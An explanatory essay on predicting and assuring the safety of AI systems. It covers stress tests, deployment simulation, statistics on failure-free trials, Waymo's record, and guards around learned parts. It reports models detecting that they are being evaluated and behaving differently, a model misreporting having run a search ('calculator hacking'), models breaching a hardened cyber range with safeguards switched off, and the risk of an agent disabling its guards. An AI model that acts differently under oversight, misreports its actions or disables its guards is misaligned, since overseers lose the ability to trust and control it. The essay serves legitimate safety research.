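OpenAI's data show how much the acceleration factor can vary. The company keeps a set of "Challenging Prompts" taken from real conversations in which its models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports four models' failure rates on these prompts and in ordinary ChatGPT use. The acceleration factor is the first rate divided by the second.

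| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent content, failures under stress | 9.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% | 16.9% |
| Violent content, failures per 100,000 replies in use | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Acceleration factor | 1,180 | 1,280 | 800 | 1,230 |
| Hateful content, failures under stress | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Hateful content, failures per 100,000 replies in use | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
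| Acceleration factor | 1,030 | 420 | 120 | 150 |

For violent content, the factor from GPT-5 would have predicted 14.3 failures per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, close to the actual 13.7. For hateful content, it would have predicted 5.6, a seventh of the actual rate. This may be because developers had improved the later models on prompts like those in the test without fixing other causes of hateful replies. For extremism, all four models had a failure rate of 0.0% under stress, but their rates in use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

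Stress tests can also introduce a cause of behaviour that is absent from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues used a GPT-5.2 detector to classify records of GPT-5.2's behaviour as real use or tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included discussion of how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of samples from tests for misalignment, compared with 0.12% in real use. If signs that it is being graded cause a model to behave well, it may behave differently without them, as the experiments on o3 suggest.

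Testers need to compare results at several levels of stress to show that the stress has not changed the cause of the failures. Suppose engineers test the maintenance assistant by revising half its manuals in one day instead of the usual 1%. If late deletion of old versions causes the failures, the test should produce about fifty times as many. Hourly updates should cut them by a factor of 24 both in the test and in ordinary use. If hourly updates work in ordinary use but remove only half the failures in the test, the stress has added another cause, such as an overloaded search function. Inside a language model, testers can check whether suppressing the same pattern of activity prevents failures in both settings. They should also check that the model cannot distinguish the stress test from ordinary work.

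Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, avoid the need for a shared cause by calculating a separate conversion for each answer. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then collect its answers to a question. Each harmful answer x counts as

probability that the original model gives x / probability that the altered model gives x.

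A harmful answer that the original model gives once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives once in 10 therefore counts as 0.001 of a failure. The average over all answers estimates the original model's failure rate, provided that the altered model can produce every harmful answer the original can. These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) pursues the same goal with a different sampling method.

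These conversions apply only to the exact question asked. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword a question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. They also used a sample of reworded questions to forecast the highest risk among the rest, with good results. But they split 25 rewordings of each question at random between the sample and the rest, so for nearly every question they forecast, the sample included another rewording of it. This is much easier than forecasting the risk of questions on new subjects.

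### A fair contest

Researchers could find out whether mechanisms improve prediction by having both sides forecast the same release. A fair contest would need five steps:

1. The organisers choose failures common enough to count, and fix a definition and a measurement period for each. They add a category for kinds of failure that nobody has listed.
2. All entrants get the same access to the model and the same testing budget. One group predicts from aggregated test scores and another from models of failure mechanisms. A third forecast simply repeats the previous model's rates.
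3. Before release, every entrant registers a rate and a range for each failure. Entrants also predict the effect of planned changes, such as removing a tool for a randomly chosen half of users.
4. After release, people who have not seen the forecasts count the failures in a random sample of real use.
5. The organisers score all the forecasts by a rule they published in advance.

The planned changes are essential. If a new AI model is used in much the same way as the last one, a forecast that repeats the old failure rates will be hard to beat. A mechanism model should have an advantage when conditions change, because it includes the reasons for those rates.

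The organisers also have to choose the scoring rule carefully. Williams and colleagues used a standard one. If an entrant predicts a failure probability p, and K of N replies fail, the penalty is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)].

The rule is proper, which means that entrants minimise their expected penalty by stating what they really believe. Suppose 20 of 100,000 replies fail. With natural logarithms, predicting 10 failures gives a penalty 3.9 points above the minimum, and predicting 40 gives one 6.1 points above it. Overestimating by a factor of two therefore adds more to the penalty than underestimating by the same factor, although underestimates are usually more dangerous. The same relative error on a failure ten times as common adds ten times as much, so the common failures determine who wins. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a proper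 rule that treats common and rare events alike and lets the organisers set a heavier penalty for underestimates.

Public incident reports cannot supply the outcomes needed to check forecasts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 487 public disclosures about AI agents, but nobody knows how many tasks those agents performed, so failure rates cannot be calculated from the reports. Developers would have to give the people counting failures access to their logs. Outside entrants could still make forecasts without private data. Williams and colleagues made forecasts by having new models continue conversations from WildChat, a public collection. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. In a related study, OpenAI found that 95% of its forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real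 rate.

If developers fix whatever a forecast warns about, the failure never occurs and an accurate forecast looks wrong. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a similar problem with ordinary product updates. Once test results decide which updates go out, developers stop measuring what those updates do, so they can't tell when the tests stop being accurate. The paper recommends still running live experiments on a random share of updates. Testing forecasts of dangerous failures in a similar way would require an isolated copy of the system.

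Nobody appears to have run such a contest between aggregated scores and mechanism models, but some researchers have adopted parts of it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a laboratory study of self-improving agents, lists every prediction its researchers registered, including those that failed. For example, they predicted that a general monitor would miss at most 10% of failures in the game Kangaroo, but it missed 12%.

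Williams and colleagues came closest with a real product. In March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their method, deployment simulation, takes real conversations with an older model and has the new one write the next reply. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes.

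Deployment simulation's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They were better than forecasts from the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, but the final comparison includes corrections made after the team had seen the outcomes. With the original March forecasts, the difference could easily have been due to chance. Deployment simulation did best where rates changed substantially. In eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was.

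The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They did not use a model of the mechanism, but one might have helped, because knowing what triggers the behaviour would have shown them which features of the real environment the simulation had to copy.

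## Can tests of the whole system replace evidence about its parts?

Someone who distrusts calculations about parts can instead assemble the system, run it and count the failures. For the maintenance assistant, testers could give technicians jobs on a training rig and record how often anyone follows a superseded procedure. They would need no structure function and no estimate of how often two parts fail together, because the parts interact in the test as they do in use. If the engineering office replaces a procedure while a technician is walking to the pipe, and the technician follows the old one, the job counts as a failure even if no analyst had thought of that sequence.

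The result of a whole-system test applies only to the conditions tested. If every job on the test rig takes five minutes and nobody updates the manuals, the test doesn't cover procedures that change halfway through a job. A count of failures also doesn't explain how they happened.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose each trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on p is the value that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

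(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Testers therefore need about 300,000 jobs without a failure to show that technicians follow a superseded procedure on fewer than one job in 100,000. If they see one failure, they need a total of about 474,000 jobs, and if they see two, about 630,000.

A system that only just meets the limit will probably not pass. If its true failure rate is one in 100,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 jobs without a failure. If the true rate is one in a million, the chance is 74%. Developers who want to prove this way that a system meets a limit have to build one that fails much less often than the limit allows.

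It is easy to run 300,000 trials on a chatbot, but human reviewers would need 25,000 hours to judge them at five minutes each. An automated grader is faster, but if it overlooks one failure in ten at random, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 3.3/n. If it overlooks every failure of a certain kind, the clean trials are no evidence about that kind. The jobs must also match the operating profile, and repeats of one job don't count as separate trials.

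Testing a whole system for the rarest harms would take too long to be practical. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use airliners as an example. All the aircraft of one type may together make up to a billion flights, and a catastrophic failure should not be expected on any of them, so the failure rate has to be about one in a billion hours. A billion hours is around 115,000 years, so a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than a century to complete them. The 3/n rule would triple that time.

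Littlewood and Strigini made the general argument in 1993. If all failure rates seemed equally likely at the start, and the system has since run for n hours without failing, the chance of another m hours without a failure is

n / (n + m).

After one failure-free year, the chance of a second is 50%. Testers need to see 99 failure-free years before the chance of another reaches 99%. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that the other kinds of evidence then available could make up for so large a shortfall in testing. Multiplying the failure rates of several less reliable programs doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued, also in 1993, that experiments can't establish this.

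### What knowledge of the design adds

Airliners fly safely because their makers do not rely on testing alone. Engineers examine how the software works and how it was built, which gives them some confidence that it contains no serious fault, and tests add to that confidence. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, someone who was 95% confident of this before testing can expect about 10n more hours without failure after seeing n hours without failure.

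A short calculation shows what this depends on. Let c be the confidence, before testing, that the system has no fault. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would pass n trials anyway. After n clean trials, the probability of a failure somewhere in the next kn trials is

(1 − c)(x − x^(k+1)) / [c + (1 − c)x].

Nobody knows x, so a cautious analyst takes the value that gives the worst answer.

| Confidence in the design before testing | Highest chance of failure with no testing | In the next n trials, after n clean ones | In the next 10n trials, after n clean ones |
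|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 40% |
| 95% | 5% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Over the longer period, most of the assurance comes from the engineer's starting confidence, shown in the first column. The clean trials reduce the risk over the next 10n from 5% to 3.6% for an engineer who starts at 95%, but leave a risk of up to 40% for one who starts at 50%.

The tenfold gain also allows a gradual release. Few copies of a new system are running in its first year, so the operator may need confidence in only 100,000 hours of use. That takes 10,000 hours of testing, or about six weeks with ten copies. If the first year passes without failures, it supports a claim about more hours of use in the second. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping and concede that it exposes the earliest users to more risk.

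For a large language model, nobody knows how to justify the 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible at present to understand a model well enough, because its inner workings come from training and engineers can't review them as they review code. Prior evidence about the ordinary parts of a system can still reduce the testing needed. For the three-sensor braking system, for instance, engineers proved what they could and ran their simulated journeys under the conditions the proof didn't cover.

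### Waymo on streets and freeways

Waymo's driverless taxis provide a long record of a whole AI system in public use. Through June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's count. Waymo estimates a rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, so the taxis' rate was 82% lower.

The human figure includes a correction for the injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32%. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, found 81% fewer injury crashes in a separate study of about 50 million driverless miles, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Together these results are strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets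 where the cars operate.

The average covers very different situations. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The record is also too short to compare deaths. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. Even if no crash involving a Waymo had killed anyone, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about 11 per billion, which is no better than the human rate. For this reason, Waymo does not yet report deaths separately.

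On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

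These events are compatible with the 82% figure. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars haven't driven enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison. It also counts only crashes, and Waymo says these events involved no injuries or collisions. A car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anyone isn't counted, although the next car to do so might hit a road worker.

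Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Before the freeways reopen, the department wants proof that the system can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A failure of the whole system led the regulator to ask for evidence about particular abilities. Waymo also judges each new version against a safety case before release and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

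### A whole cyberattack for $168

Capability evaluations can likewise test parts or wholes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short, separate hacking tasks at least once over repeated attempts, and succeeded 59% of the time on average in longer attack scenarios. These results are scored differently, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much ability is lost when the model has to combine the steps. Testers have to run the whole attack to measure that loss.

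The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models on a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack exercises. The range, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research. Each model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password. AISI had not built in a route to it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

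Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. This shows, with 95% confidence, that its success rate on this range is above about 78%. Showing that a system can do something takes far fewer trials than showing that it almost never will. At the same cost and speed per run, 300,000 runs would cost about $50 million and take more than 500 years of running time, though testers could run many at once.

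The result rules out any argument that these models can't break into a small, hardened network without human help. It doesn't show how often they would succeed against a real company. The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system was there to respond to alarms and shut out an intruder during those 15 hours. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and one Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. However, AISI thinks that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could each make the attack stronger.

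AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it tested a whole attack but not the product that OpenAI offers to the public. An analyst estimating how often a criminal with an ordinary account would succeed must again combine evidence about parts, namely the chance of getting past the safeguards and the chance of then completing the attack against active defenders.

### When a change voids the evidence

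GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the range did not predict how its successors would perform. Trials without failures are evidence about the system tested, and a new model, prompt or tool makes it a different system. Small changes can have large effects. Training on insecure code changed GPT-4o's answers to unrelated questions, and rewording a question made Phi-4 far more likely to answer harmfully. If the maintenance assistant gains the ability to open valves, it can injure people in ways its earlier trials could not have revealed.

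Frequent updates can prevent developers from ever collecting enough evidence about any one version. If the assistant handles 10,000 jobs a day, it needs 30 days to reach 300,000. If the developer replaces the model every two weeks, no version handles more than 140,000 jobs, and even a perfect record supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one in 47,000.

Pooling the versions gives a larger sample, but applying the result to the current version assumes that the updates didn't affect safety. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's technology may have changed since its cars drove many of those miles. Waymo pools the versions because dividing the record would weaken the statistics, and it notes that recent miles make up a larger share of the total than older ones. The pooled figure is a reasonable measure of the fleet's record so far, but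 weaker evidence about the next release.

Engineers who understand a system's parts can sometimes keep relying on earlier trials after an update. If the update changes only how the assistant prints page numbers, and they can show that nothing else depends on that code, the earlier trials still apply. They can't make the same argument about a retrained language model, because the training may have altered any of its parameters.

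Monitoring provides evidence from the real mix of jobs, including jobs that no tester would have thought of. It can also catch the minor incidents that precede serious ones. Airlines must report such incidents promptly, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. The incident with the Waymo cars in the work zone was a warning that came before any injury.

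But monitoring works by letting some failures happen. Suppose an update raises the assistant's failure rate to one in 1,000. The operator needs about 3,000 jobs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and should expect three by then. That takes about seven hours if every job uses the new version, or 30 days if only 1% of jobs do. The slower release is still safer because restoring the old version takes time. During that delay, the new version fails about ten times a day if it handles every job, but only once every ten days if it handles 1% of them. If the failure is a catastrophe, even one is too many, and monitoring helps only when milder failures with the same cause come earlier.

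### Simple checks around learned parts

If nobody can test the whole system enough or understand its learned parts, engineers can try to depend on those parts less. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want developers to build systems that use AI safely instead of pursuing "Safe AI". Engineers would start with what the system is for and what harm it could do, and use this to work out how rare each failure must be. They would treat the learned parts as untrusted and place them behind guards, outside checks that can block a dangerous action. The best guards are simple enough to assure by conventional methods.

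Aviation gives some support for starting with hazards. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check the aircraft's systems against their safety requirements. The mistakes were in the requirements. For example, the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX did not deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. American regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but they assess software only as part of a particular aircraft.

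For the maintenance assistant and its pressurised pipe, a guard could be a lock that keeps the pipe's cover shut until a gauge reads zero. It needs no information about procedures or manuals. An injury then requires a dangerous instruction and a failure of the lock:

P(injury) = P(dangerous instruction) × P(lock fails, given a dangerous instruction).

To show that dangerous instructions get past the lock on fewer than one job in 100,000, testers could show that such instructions occur on fewer than one job in 1,000 and that the lock fails on fewer than one in 100 of those occasions. By the 3/n rule, this takes 3,000 jobs with no dangerous instructions and 300 tests with no lock failures, instead of 300,000 jobs in which no dangerous instruction gets past the lock. Testers would then have 95% confidence in each figure, but possibly only 90% in both together. About 3,700 jobs and 370 tests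 would raise that to at least 95%. The calculation doesn't assume that dangerous instructions and lock failures are independent, as long as the lock is tested under the conditions in which dangerous instructions occur.

A guard like this is possible only when checking is simpler than doing the job. Even a simple rule such as "do not enter a closed lane" needs a guard that can recognise cones, signs and barriers, which takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will use AI, and recommend building them differently from the system they check. The gain in safety is very hard to measure, though, because the guard and the system may still fail together.

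Guards help least when a general-purpose model does nearly all the work. A company that uses one for research and correspondence would struggle to define a correct answer, let alone check for it automatically. The model's developer doesn't know what every customer will use it for, so much of the hazard analysis falls to the customers. Harm can also come from a model that does exactly what its user asks. The attacks on Zero Energy succeeded, and a guard that looked for malfunctions would have found none. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge these difficulties, and for the most general systems they rely partly on defences outside the system and on society's ability to recover.

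They go too far when they call the alignment of opaque models intractable and urge developers to give it up. The model's failure rate still matters, because if dangerous instructions became ten times as common, the lock would have to be ten times as reliable to keep the risk the same. In their longer 2024 report, they are more moderate and see merit in both outside checks and improving the model. A guard also has to withstand the model it guards. The two OpenAI models got through defences that security specialists had designed and reviewed, so a capable agent might be able to disable any guard it can reach over a network. The lock on the pipe should therefore have no connection to the assistant.
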